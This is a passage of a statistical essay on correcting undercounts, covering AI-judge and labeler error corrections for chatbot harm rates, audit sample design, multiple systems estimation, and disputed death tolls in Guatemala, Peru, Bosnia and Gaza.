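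| The same, with the best possible weight on cheap labels | ±670 | ±830 |

The company would do much better to ignore the eager labeler's labels than to correct them in either standard way. Rogan–Gladen does worst in both columns because it divides by r − f, which is about 0.60 for the cautious labeler and 0.79 for the eager one, and dividing by a number below 1 magnifies the sampling error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the trusted sample is a random part of the data. But Rogan–Gladen can use error rates from a separate, much larger study, if those rates still apply.

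The last row uses a refinement called *PPI++* (2023), which gives cheap labels less weight when they are poor. Its developers claimed that its intervals "always improve" on those from trusted labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail in small samples, because the user has to estimate the right weight from the same few trusted labels. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between cheap and trusted labels exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of trusted labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50. The usual version of the method can also overstate its precision. In a test on protein data with 20 trusted labels, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

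Small samples are even less useful when harm is rare. A random sample of 100 chatbot conversations has an 82% chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case it can't be used to estimate how many the labeler misses.

AI judges often save no human work. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer exam questions and judge one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and target. They then compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate each judge for a Rogan–Gladen correction with the number needed to get an equally precise estimate by grading a random sample directly. The judge saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs, and in none on a second test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as grading directly. The calculation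 also favored the judges, because it left out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate them.

### Putting bounds on a judge's errors

With few trusted labels, an estimate of r or f can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by restricting each rate to a range. With those limits in place, the method searches for the harm rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that together best fit the human and AI labels.

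Shen and colleagues calculate the bounds from the human-labeled sample, using ranges that have a 75% probability of containing each rate. For example, if the judge caught 12 of 20 harmful responses, its sensitivity would have to lie between roughly 47% and 71%. More human labels narrow the range. The bounds could also come from outside knowledge.

In tests on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a small language model, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best rival methods. A version that first grouped cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The method should also beat trusted labels alone when human labels are scarce, provided the judge separates harmful from harmless cases reasonably well and the bounds are about right.

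Fixed bounds that exclude the true error rates create a bias that more data cannot remove. According to Shen and colleagues' formulas, the bound on the false positive rate, f, matters most when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a small error in f shifts the result about 500 times as much as an error of the same size in r.

A developer may be tempted to choose the bounds on the error rates itself. If the chatbot company knew both rates exactly, its margin of error would fall from ±880 to about ±130. It could report about the same margin without any evidence by asserting very narrow bounds. Calculating the bounds from human labels avoids this, but any bias in the labels carries over into the bounds.

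### What breaks the correction

All of these methods assume that the labeler makes the same kinds of mistakes in the trusted sample as in the rest of the data. A product update can break that assumption. Suppose the company measures r and f in January and releases a new version of the chatbot in June. The new version mentions dangerous drugs more often when it refuses a request, so the labelers' false positive rate rises from 0.05% to 0.10%. They now mark 2,198 conversations, and correcting that number with the January error rates gives about 2,830. The company would report a 42% rise in harm even though the amount of harm had not changed.

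In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real example of this problem when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. The gap between a judge's sensitivity and its false positive rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. When Fiedler corrected for the judge's errors using the same error rates for both models, the comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. In simulations, this shared correction could be worse than no correction. A company therefore needs a new trusted sample for each model it compares, and after each major update.

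A gold set of mostly easy cases can mislead even if every label in it is right. Suppose the chatbot's labelers catch 760 of 800 severe conversations but only 440 of 1,200 borderline ones, which is 60% overall. If the company builds its gold set from user complaints, it might contain 90 severe conversations for every 10 borderline ones. The labelers' sensitivity would then appear to be 89%, and the corrected count would be about 1,350 instead of 2,000, almost the same wrong answer as with the biased experts.

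Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly won't reveal its errors on hard cases, because it tends to repeat them. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge each item ten times. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard statistical method that estimates error rates from repeated judgments, without any trusted labels, underestimated the models' total error rate in all 42 settings tested. A method that accounted for the repeated errors did much better, but still did poorly when the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

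The trusted labels may also be wrong. If the outside experts mislabel 0.1% of harmless conversations, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 false positives alongside 20 truly harmful cases, and the corrected count will be about 50% too high. Choi and colleagues show that the same algebra can correct the experts' labels if their error rates are known. If those rates are unknown and each case has only one label, no calculation can recover the true rate of harm.

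Experts can miss cases because harm is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labelers missed more cases as the cases became rarer. In one experiment, when 10% of the items were positive, the average labeler missed 51.1% of the positive items. Combining more people's judgments did not help, because a majority vote misses a case whenever most of the voters do. Levari and colleagues found the opposite effect with colored dots, where people widened their definition of blue as blue dots became rarer. An auditor therefore cannot assume that either effect will dominate.

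One way to reduce misses is to mix known harmful conversations into the experts' queue and leave them out of the calculation. But labelers in the same experiments also raised more false alarms when positives were common, so a second expert should check each conversation the first marks as harmful.

### Who should draw, label and hold the sample

An outside auditor should draw the sample from the complete log after the month has ended and the company's labels are final. If the company picks the conversations, it can fill the sample with easy ones, and if it knows the selection in advance, its labelers can label those conversations more carefully. The sample has to include unmarked conversations. The auditor should publish the selection method so that others can check that each case has the right weight.

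The people who label the sample should not work for the company or depend on it for future contracts. Outsiders may misread the company's policy, which its own experts know best, so those experts should label the same conversations separately and explain any disagreements in writing. The auditor can then publish a corrected count under each set of labels. If the outsiders' labels give 2,000 and the company's give 1,333, readers can see how much the disputed cases affect the count and read the reasons on both sides. Outsiders can have a stake too, so their false positive rate needs the same scrutiny as the company's sensitivity.

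The auditor should also keep the sample and its labels away from the team that builds the company's filter or AI judge. If that team can see them, it can adjust the judge until the judge catches 90% of the harmful conversations in the sample but still only 60% elsewhere. The corrected count would again fall to about 1,333, even with a random draw and perfect labels.

The auditor's staff can read users' private conversations on a secure system at the company, so the conversations don't have to be copied to another organization. This keeps the sample from the company as long as its own staff cannot see which conversations the auditor's staff have opened. Each sample also needs an expiry date, because the judge, the chatbot and its users all change. Once the auditor has drawn a replacement, the company can use the old sample for training.

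## Estimating the cases that every list missed

The best way to correct a company's count is with a random sample from its complete log. But a company can refuse to open its log, and nobody keeps a complete log of the dead in a war. In either case, outsiders can use multiple systems estimation, which estimates the total from the overlap between partial lists that different people compiled for different reasons.

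### The two-list estimate

Suppose users complain to the company about 600 of the chatbot's harmful conversations in a month. A consumer group runs an outside register and has collected 300 harmful conversations from the same month, of which 90 are also among the complaints. The complaints therefore cover 90 of the register's 300 cases, or 30%. If the register's cases are typical in this respect, the complaints cover 30% of all harmful conversations too:

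90 ÷ 300 = 600 ÷ N

Solving for N gives the two-list estimate, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the lists and m is the number of cases on both:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 600 × 300 ÷ 90 = 2,000

Together, the two lists contain 810 different conversations, so the estimated total of 2,000 implies that 1,190 are on neither. The 95% interval for the total, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 1,700 to 2,300.

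Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, trace the idea to John Graunt, who used similar reasoning to estimate London's population in 1661. Biologists later used the formula to count fish in closed reservoirs. It gives the right answer, apart from chance, under these conditions:

- Being on one list does not make a case more or less likely to be on the other.
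- Both lists cover the same cases, which here means the same month, users and definition of harm.
- On at least one of the lists, every case has the same chance of appearing.
- Every case on the lists is real.
- Whoever compares the lists finds all the matches and makes no false ones.

Mistakes in the last two usually push the estimate up. If the register holds only screenshots and staff overlook 30 of the 90 matches, the estimate rises to 3,000. If 150 harmless conversations are mistakenly included among the complaints, the formula gives 750 × 300 ÷ 90 = 2,500. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of references to results in a computer-checked proof, describes this as a familiar problem for ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples. A laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, which raises the estimated population.

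### Why lists overlap too much or too little

If the same two lists had 150 cases in common, the estimate would be 1,200, and with 45 in common it would be 4,000. The true number could be 2,000 in both cases, because dependence between sources can make the estimate too low or too high.

*Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (Bhuyan and Chatterjee, 2022) distinguishes two ways lists become dependent. One list can directly affect another, or some cases can be easier to record than others.

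A company with a stake in a low count could exploit direct dependence between the lists without hiding anything. Suppose it forwards 200 complaints that the register lacks. The register grows to 500 real cases and the overlap to 290. The estimate falls to 600 × 500 ÷ 290, or about 1,030, even though outsiders now know more about the harm.

Differences between cases are harder to spot. The table shows two ways of splitting the 2,000 harmful conversations into groups. The lists are independent within each group, but the totals across groups are misleading.

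| Group | Harmful conversations | In complaints | In register | In both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 480 | 240 | 144 | 800 |
| Borderline | 1,200 | 120 | 60 | 6 | 1,200 |
| Severe and borderline together | 2,000 | 600 | 300 | 150 | 1,200 |
| Adult users | 1,000 | 550 | 60 | 33 | 1,000 |
| Teenage users | 1,000 | 50 | 240 | 12 | 1,000 |
| Adults and teenagers together | 2,000 | 600 | 300 | 45 | 4,000 |

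Severe conversations are more likely to reach both lists, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. When the split is by age, adults tend to complain to the company while teenagers are more likely to reach the register, perhaps through their schools, so the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of lists that overlap more or less than independent lists would. Death certificates and hospital records are both more likely to include severe cancers. Clinics that serve different neighborhoods share few patients. In the study of the computer-checked proof, a search by name found only 21.4% of the citations that a search by label had found, because an author who has used either the name or the label has no need to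 use the other.

An analyst who knows what makes the cases different can estimate each group separately and add the results, which gives 2,000 in both halves of the table. But small groups have few matches. The borderline estimate depends on just six, and with three it would be 2,400.

### What a third list adds

An analyst with only two lists cannot measure the dependence between them, but a third list can help. Suppose the complaints and the register share 150 cases, and users have also donated 400 harmful conversations to researchers. Suppose too that every harmful conversation had the same 20% chance of being donated.

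| | Donated | Not donated |
|---|---|---|
| In complaints and register | 30 | 120 |
| In complaints only | 90 | 360 |
| In register only | 30 | 120 |
| In neither | 250 | unknown |

The analyst can begin by comparing the estimates from different pairs of lists. The complaints and the register together give an estimate of 1,200, but either one paired with the donations gives 2,000. This disagreement suggests that at least one pair is dependent.

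Another check treats the 400 donated conversations as a small population of known size. Of these, 120 appear in the complaints, 60 in the register and 30 in both. The two-list formula gives 120 × 60 ÷ 30 = 240, far below 400, so the complaints and the register must overlap more among donated conversations than the formula assumes. Binette and Steorts apply such tests, which they call internal consistency checks, to data on modern slavery.

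The analyst can then estimate the unknown number while allowing for the dependence. Among donated conversations, its strength is given by the odds ratio:

(in both × in neither) ÷ (in complaints only × in register only) = (30 × 250) ÷ (90 × 30) ≈ 2.78

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the lists are independent. If the same ratio of 2.78 holds for conversations that nobody donated, the missing number is:

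2.78 × 360 × 120 ÷ 120 ≈ 1,000

The three lists together contain 1,000 different conversations, so the estimated total is 2,000. The analyst did not need to know that severity caused the overlap.

But nobody can check whether the ratio is the same for conversations that nobody donated. If it were half as large, 500 conversations would be missing and the total would be 1,500. If it were twice as large, the total would be 3,000. All three totals fit the seven known counts perfectly. With more lists, an analyst can model more kinds of dependence, but the number of cases on no list is always unknown, and estimating it requires an assumption about how it relates to the known counts. Binette and Steorts prove that no estimate can be reliable without such an assumption, and point out that the data cannot show whether it is true.

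Sun and colleagues therefore propose reporting a range. If the analyst assumes only that the ratio for undonated conversations is between half and twice the ratio for donated ones, the total lies between 1,500 and 3,000, before allowing for chance. Reporting this range shows readers how much the answer depends on the assumption. As with the bounds on a judge's errors, the assumed range should be based on evidence, here about how people compiled the lists.

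### Guatemala and Kosovo

The best-known uses of the method concern deaths in which a government was a suspect. During Guatemala's civil war, which lasted from 1960 to 1996, and in its aftermath, the Catholic Church, a coalition of human rights groups and a truth commission organized by the United Nations each collected testimony separately. Analysts matched the victims across the three lists. *How many Peruvians have died?* (Ball, Asher and colleagues, 2003) reports that the analysts' estimate was the core of the commission's finding that the war killed more than 200,000 people. Some of the paper's authors had worked on that estimate.

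The breakdown by ethnicity mattered more than the total. In some regions, 40% or more of the indigenous people counted in the 1981 census had been killed by 1983. Indigenous people were killed at five to eight times the rate of others. The commission relied partly on these results when it found that the army had committed acts of genocide against the Mayan people. A raw list could have shown such a difference just because one group was more willing to testify, and the overlap estimate was meant to correct for that.

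Analysts studied who had caused the deaths of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo between March and June 1999, when NATO was bombing Yugoslavia. They estimated killings by time and place and compared them with refugee movements. They rejected the explanations that NATO or the Kosovo Liberation Army, an Albanian guerrilla force, had caused the violence, because neither fit the timing and location of the deaths. The prosecution of former Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević later used this work as expert evidence. Because the argument was about timing, the main danger was that the dependence between lists might have changed from week to week.

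Members of the same small team worked on Guatemala, Kosovo and Peru, so the three cases are not independent evidence that the method works. Peru is a much harder test because a critic reanalyzed the data and a large new list appeared afterward.

### Peru: a disputed total and a disputed culprit

From 1980 to 2000, the Peruvian state fought the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission received reports of about 24,000 dead or disappeared. Ball and colleagues estimated for the commission that the true number was 69,280, with a 95% interval from 61,007 to 77,552. They attributed 46% of the deaths to the Shining Path, 30% to the state and 24% to other or unidentified killers.

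The total was far above the figures most people had used. Ball and colleagues found this disturbing but perhaps not surprising, since most of the victims were poor peasants in remote areas. They also checked the result against census data for Ayacucho, the region with the most deaths. Their overlap estimate there was 26,259, and comparing the 1981 and 1993 censuses implied that even more people were missing.

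The lists differed greatly on who had done the killing. The figures below come from *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019). The last row is from a government survey that was not available to the commission's analysts.

| List | Victims | Killed by Shining Path | Killed by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth commission | 17,596 | 51% | 34% |
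| National ombudsman | 3,965 | 5% | 91% |
| COMISEDH, a human rights group | 3,172 | 2% | 92% |
| Government survey, published 2006 | 20,468 | 61% | 30% |

As with the adults and teenagers in the chatbot example, victims of the Shining Path were likely to be on the commission's list and unlikely to be on the older ones. The analysts therefore had to estimate deaths separately for each perpetrator, and they also divided the country into 59 areas. But in 50 of these areas, the lists had too few Shining Path victims in common for a direct estimate. The analysts instead estimated the deaths caused by the state and the Shining Path together, then subtracted their estimate of the deaths caused by the state.

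The economist Silvio Rendon objected to this subtraction. In 2012 he had estimated the toll at 28,000 and attributed 60% of the deaths to the state. The newspaper *Correo* put his figures on its front page, according to Global Voices' *Peru* (2012). In *Capturing correctly* (Rendon, 2019), he raised his estimate to 48,000 but still found that the state had killed more people than the Shining Path. He made direct estimates for the nine areas with enough overlap and extrapolated to the rest of the country.

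Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2019) replied by adding the government survey to the older lists, which raised the number of known Shining Path victims from 9,336 to 17,687. One of Rendon's estimates of all Shining Path victims, known and unknown, was 15,089. That estimate could be right only if the analysts had missed about 2,600 matches between the survey and the older lists, on top of the 4,091 they found.

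Manrique-Vallier and Ball also identified a bias in Rendon's choice of areas. He estimated an area directly only if its lists overlapped enough, and a large overlap tends to produce a low estimate. They could test his method in the district of Chungui, where a local organization had compiled an extra list. When they left that list out and applied his method to the others, the estimate was 206 victims of the Shining Path, with an interval from 204 to 208, although 422 were already known.

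Rendon replied in the same journal, *Research & Politics*, that his main estimate was 18,341, which is above the known number and much closer to it than the commission's 31,331. He also noted that the survey data were provisional and that the nine areas contained 44% of the known Shining Path victims. His most damaging criticism was of the subtraction method. In 26 areas, the commission's chosen model predicted a negative number of killings for at least one combination of lists.

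The two-list formula provides a rough check that doesn't depend on either side's model. The older lists contain 9,336 Shining Path victims, the survey contains 12,442, and 4,091 are in both:

9,336 × 12,442 ÷ 4,091 ≈ 28,400

If the true number were 18,341 and the sources were independent, they would share about 6,300 victims. Rendon's figure therefore requires either many missed matches or sources that reached quite different victims. Different victims are possible, since the survey teams may have visited other villages. But his figure also implies that 96% of the people the Shining Path killed are already on a list, which is hard to believe of a war fought largely in remote mountains.

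Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont then made a new estimate with up to seven lists. They compared names in three passes, used dates and places to separate people with similar names, and identified 34,962 individual victims in 49,833 records. The victims on the lists alone outnumber the total of 28,000 that Rendon proposed in 2012. They replaced the subtraction with a model that sorts victims into hidden groups with different chances of appearing on each list.

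Their results still depended heavily on how they divided the data. Separating victims only by perpetrator gave a total of 80,562. Separating them by region as well lowered the total to 64,212 with 12 regions and 59,900 with 26. To avoid choosing regions that gave a result they liked, two of the researchers ran the calculations and hid the results from the third, who drew the boundaries from knowledge of the conflict. After assigning the deaths with no known perpetrator, they recommended a total of 58,234, with an interval from 56,741 to 61,289. A less conservative version gave 65,958.

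The new estimates still identify the Shining Path as the main perpetrator. With 26 regions and before the unattributed deaths were assigned, they were about 29,800 deaths for the Shining Path and 18,100 for the state. All three researchers had worked on the original study and had a stake in defending it, but the large new list, which came from a government survey, supports this finding.

The commission's total held up less well. The new estimate of 58,234 is below the commission's entire 95% interval, which allowed only for chance, not for a change of model. Rendon was right that the subtraction method was weak, and its inventors have since abandoned it. But his conclusion about who killed the most people is probably wrong.

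### Bosnia: when better records lower the toll

Statistical work raised the accepted toll in Peru but lowered it in Bosnia. During the 1992–1995 war in Bosnia, officials and journalists often spoke of 200,000 dead or more. After the war, researchers compiled the dead by name and demographers compared lists of victims with census records, which brought the toll down to about 100,000. Overlap estimates also contributed. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues cite one for the whole war and another for the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica.

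No list of names supported the wartime figure, so nobody could check it against other records. The government was under siege and asking for foreign help, so it had little reason to question a high number. The figure could spread without anyone lying, because it was the only one most people had heard.

Long lists of names also make the total less sensitive to dependence. If the lists contain 90% of the dead, a 50% error in the estimate of missing deaths shifts the total by 5%. In the two-list chatbot example, where the lists contain only 810 of the 2,000 cases, the same error would shift the total by 30%. The share of an estimate that comes from named cases is therefore one of the first things to check. That share was about a third for the commission's toll in Peru and is about 60% for the new one.

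### Modern slavery and migrant deaths

Known cases make up a much smaller share of Britain's best-known estimate of modern slavery. The Home Office estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in the UK in 2013, and the figure formed part of the strategy behind the Modern Slavery Act 2015. The lists, from bodies such as the police, local authorities and charities, named 2,744 people. In the data Binette and Steorts reproduce, 2,523 of them were on only one list. The estimate of up to 10,000 hidden victims therefore depends on how the lists overlapped for the other 221 people.

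Critics doubted the method's assumptions and the stability and accuracy of its results. Binette and Steorts show that the dispute almost exactly repeated one from the 1990s over the method's use in epidemiology. Similar doubts had led the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet to give the method up in the 1820s. The method is particularly hard to apply to victims of slavery. They may be afraid of the police, and an organization that finds a victim may refer them to another, which puts the same person on two lists. The UK lists also include potential victims, some of whom may not be victims.

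Defenders of the method can fairly reply that there may be no better one, since ordinary surveys rarely reach people whom traffickers control. That justifies trying it and publishing a range, but the result still isn't precise enough to judge whether slavery has risen or fallen by a tenth.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) applies the method to migrants who die crossing the central Mediterranean. It uses the Missing Migrants Project, a database kept by the UN's migration agency. The database records 25,712 deaths in 1,562 incidents from 2014 to 2025. The paper's 95% interval for the true number of deaths is 31,922 to 41,413.

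An unrecorded shipwreck is missing from both the list of incidents and the total of deaths. Zens and Sigman therefore estimated how many incidents were missed and how many people died in each. Larger shipwrecks were more likely to be reported, so the database probably contains a larger share of the deaths (62% to 81%) than of the incidents (53% to 72%). If Zens and Sigman had assumed that missed incidents were as deadly as recorded ones, which killed 16.5 people on average, they would have overestimated the deaths.

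The four lists in this study are less separate than those in Guatemala or Peru. Zens and Sigman made them by sorting the sources named in the database into international organizations, governments, charities and media. If the project's staff recorded a UN report and did not add a newspaper article about the same shipwreck, the lists would overlap too little and the estimate would be too high. If newspapers copied government press releases, the lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. The model allows for some dependence between lists, and the researchers also tried sorting the sources into three and five lists.

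The method also cannot detect a boat that sank without survivors, witnesses or wreckage. Such a boat had no chance of appearing on any list, so the overlaps between lists cannot reveal it. The interval describes the toll much better than the recorded number alone, but the true toll could be higher than its upper end.

### AI judges that miss the same cases

An AI company could produce several lists very cheaply by having different AI judges label the same conversations. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose two judges never recognize dangerous fasting advice, which accounts for 800 of the chatbot's 2,000 harmful conversations. Each catches 80% of the other 1,200, independently of the other judge. They find 960 each, with 768 in common:

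960 × 960 ÷ 768 = 1,200

The estimate leaves out all the fasting conversations. Adding ten more judges that also miss them would make it more precise but no more accurate.

False alarms can push the estimate the other way. If each judge also marks 499 harmless conversations, with no overlap between the two sets, the lists grow to 1,459 each and the estimate rises to about 2,770. To prevent this, people would have to check every marked conversation before comparing the lists, so the method would save much less work.

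Several studies from 2026 measured how often AI judges share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if they made mistakes independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

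Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, found that its 21 judge configurations were also worth about 2.6. Errors were more correlated between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34), so a judge from another family adds more than a new prompt for the same model, though still much less than an independent source would.

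Judges of a different design may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied two "decision models," which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. For each model, they took its most confident wrong verdicts and checked how three ordinary AI judges had ruled on the same items.

| Decision model | Ordinary judges repeated the error | Expected if errors were independent |
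|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The samples were small, with 84 errors for each model. Some of these "errors" were on items where the human raters disagreed, so a few may be reasonable readings that most raters did not share. None of the three studies measured harm labels, so the correlations for a chatbot's harmful conversations could be higher or lower. But the pattern appeared in different tasks with different models, and a company that assumes its judges are independent would need its own evidence.

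The method carries similar risks when used to estimate AI agents' unlogged actions. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, found that estimates based on the overlap between incomplete logs can be accurate but can also be wrong without any sign in the result.

Lists of harmful conversations are most useful when users get onto them in different ways. Complaints, calls to a poison center and conversations donated to researchers are all incomplete, but what puts a user on one list does not always put them on the others. If an AI judge supplies another list, people should confirm its cases before the lists are compared. Someone who does not know whether a mistake would raise or lower the total should also check a sample of the matches.

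The published result should give the number of cases for every combination of lists, such as the number found in complaints and donations but not in the register. Readers can then leave out a list they distrust or try a different assumption about dependence. With the three lists above, they could see that at least 1,000 harmful conversations are known, that the best estimate is 2,000, and that the difference depends on an assumption nobody can test.

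## Comparing a list with a survey when each side disputes the other: Gaza

An overlap estimate depends on an assumption about how the lists are related. A household survey does not use the lists, so researchers can check a list against it. They have done this in Gaza. Israel long cast doubt on the local Health Ministry's death toll, and critics now dispute the survey that found the toll too low.

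The war began on 7 October 2023, when an attack led by Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in Israel. Gaza's health ministry had counted 73,456 Palestinian dead by 31 August 2026, more than ten months into a ceasefire, according to WAFA's *Gaza death toll rises to 73,456* (2026).

People who argue about this number often merge three questions: how many people died by violence, how many of them were civilians, and how many others died because the war cut them off from food or medical care. The ministry's list is meant to answer only the first. Checking it against other counts takes four steps:

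1. Put all the figures on the same dates and the same definition.
2. Compare subgroups as well as totals.
3. List the inputs that the counts share.
4. Look for findings that go against the interests of whoever reports them.

### How the ministry builds its list

Most names come from hospitals and morgues, whose staff record each body in an electronic database. Since January 2024, families have also been able to report deaths through an online form. The ministry at first added these reports without checking them, but a judicial committee has reviewed them since October 2024 (Epstein, 2025, *Assessing the Gaza Death Toll After Eighteen Months of War*). Of the 50,021 names on the list of 23 March 2025, 38,952 came from hospitals and morgues and 11,069 from families.

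Nearly every entry on that list has a name, age, sex and valid ID number. It gives no dates of death and does not separate fighters from civilians. The ministry says it counts only direct deaths from the war. Iraq Body Count's *Gaza’s victim details and victim deniers* describes an internal version from April 2025 in which the ministry had excluded 396 deaths as indirect. One woman, a cancer patient who died three months after her treatment stopped, was on three public lists before the ministry removed her.

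The list was weakest in the war's first winter, when many hospitals had shut down. The ministry filled the gap with deaths from "media reports," which reached 15,070 in March 2024, almost half the total. It then moved these deaths into the other categories until none were left in the media category. Epstein found that whenever the ministry revised its hospital or family figures, it changed the media figure by exactly the same amount in the opposite direction. The published total therefore looked stable while the records behind it changed a great deal. The ministry said it removed one media report for each new family report, but this doesn't explain why media reports rose when it withdrew family reports.

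The ministry also removes names from its list. It removed 1,772 between August and October 2024, after living people complained that it had listed them as dead, and another 1,896 by March 2025. Some critics called the removals evidence of fraud. One cited 881 ID numbers that had disappeared from the list. Iraq Body Count found that 564 of these had never been valid, and that 100 of the people were still on the list under a corrected ID.

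The ministry answers to Hamas, which gains support abroad from a high toll, while Israel gains from a low one. Families have reasons both to report deaths and to hide them, since they need a death certificate to claim benefits but, according to Epstein, Hamas presses fighters' families to keep quiet about their losses. The ministry's record in earlier wars was good. *No evidence of inflated mortality reporting from the Gaza Ministry of Health* reports that its counts differed from United Nations figures by 1.5% to 3.8%, and from the Israeli Foreign Ministry's figure for the 2014 war by 8.0%. But the hospitals had not collapsed in those wars, so that record is weak evidence of how many deaths the ministry has missed in this one.

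### Matching the dates and definitions

Two studies estimate the number of violent deaths, including those missing from the list. *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) used the overlap between the ministry's hospital records, its online form and obituaries on social media. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) used a household survey. Michael Spagat, who led the survey, also wrote the 2024 reappraisal of the Iraq tolls.

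| Study | Period | Data | Violent deaths | 95% interval | Ministry's figure for the same dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaluddine and colleagues | 7 October 2023 to 30 June 2024 | Three overlapping lists | 64,260 | 55,298 to 78,525 | about 37,900 |
| Spagat and colleagues | 7 October 2023 to 5 January 2025 | 2,000 households with 9,729 members | 75,200 | 63,600 to 86,800 | about 49,090 |

By these estimates, the ministry had recorded 59% of violent deaths by the end of June 2024 and 65% by early January 2025.

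The survey's figure of 75,200 covers a period that ended almost 20 months before the ministry's latest total of 73,456. The ministry's figure was a third lower then, so the similarity between the two totals does not confirm the survey's result.

The count for a given period also depends on the version of the list. The August 2024 list named 34,344 people, but Iraq Body Count found that later versions named 41,976 for the same period, because the ministry had identified more of the dead. A comparison should therefore state both the period a figure covers and when the ministry published it.

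The survey's interviewers worked from 30 December 2024 to 5 January 2025. Fighting kept them out of northern Gaza, Gaza City and Rafah, so they covered those areas by interviewing families displaced from them who were living in tents and shelters in Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah, the two districts they could reach. They selected 200 places and ten households in each. One adult from each household listed everyone who had lived together on 6 October 2023, then said what had happened to each person. Each of the 393 violent deaths reported to the interviewers represents about 190 in Gaza as a whole, compared with about 2,000 in the 2006 Iraq survey.

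No one could report the deaths in families with no survivors. The interviewers also could not reach the 449,000 to 494,000 people who had stayed in the closed areas. Spagat and colleagues calculate that higher death rates there could raise their estimate by 7% to 27%.

### Comparing subgroups

A labeler with a stake in the count may distort the mix of victims without changing the total. Women, children and older people make up 54.0% of the ministry's list and 56.2% of the deaths in the survey. If the ministry had invented women and children or left out fighters, the share on its list would be higher than the survey's.

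| Group | Ministry's list | Survey | Ministry's figure as a share of the survey's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, children and people over 64 | about 26,500 | 42,200 | 63% |
| Men aged 18 to 64 | about 22,600 | 32,900 | 69% |
| All violent deaths | 49,090 | 75,200 | 65% |

Figures from the Government Media Office, which Hamas also runs, show what the distortion would look like. On 23 March 2025, the office gave the same total as the ministry, 50,021 dead, but claimed that 30,319 of them were women and children, while the ministry's list had 25,403. Epstein notes that the office had neither the authority nor the capacity to collect death records, and that the United Nations still relayed its figures for months. The ministry had much the same stake in the count, but it published names that outsiders could check.

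Errors in single entries can also be checked to see whether they favor the side that compiled the list. The Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, alleged that the August 2024 list recorded 103 men as women and so inflated the number of women killed. Iraq Body Count looked for mistakes in both directions. After setting aside common unisex names, it found 85 men who seemed to be listed as women and 81 women who seemed to be listed as men. The list contained twice as many men as women, so random errors would be expected to mislabel about twice as many men as women. The nearly equal counts therefore do not support the allegation that the list was skewed to inflate deaths among women.

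In the table, women, children and older people account for about 60% of the gap between the list and the survey, whereas Epstein expected unrecorded deaths to be mostly fighters, who often die in tunnels or remote places. The survey's interval is too wide to rule out Epstein's view. The survey also counts another 12,200 missing people as alive, more than two thirds of them men aged 18 to 64. If all 12,200 had died, violent deaths would rise to about 87,400 and the share of women, children and older people would fall to 52.2%.

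### Listing the shared inputs

Spagat and colleagues describe the similar results of the survey and the overlap study as a rare case of one method validating another. The agreement is real evidence, but two of the overlap study's three lists came from the ministry, so the study is not fully independent of the ministry count it was used to check.

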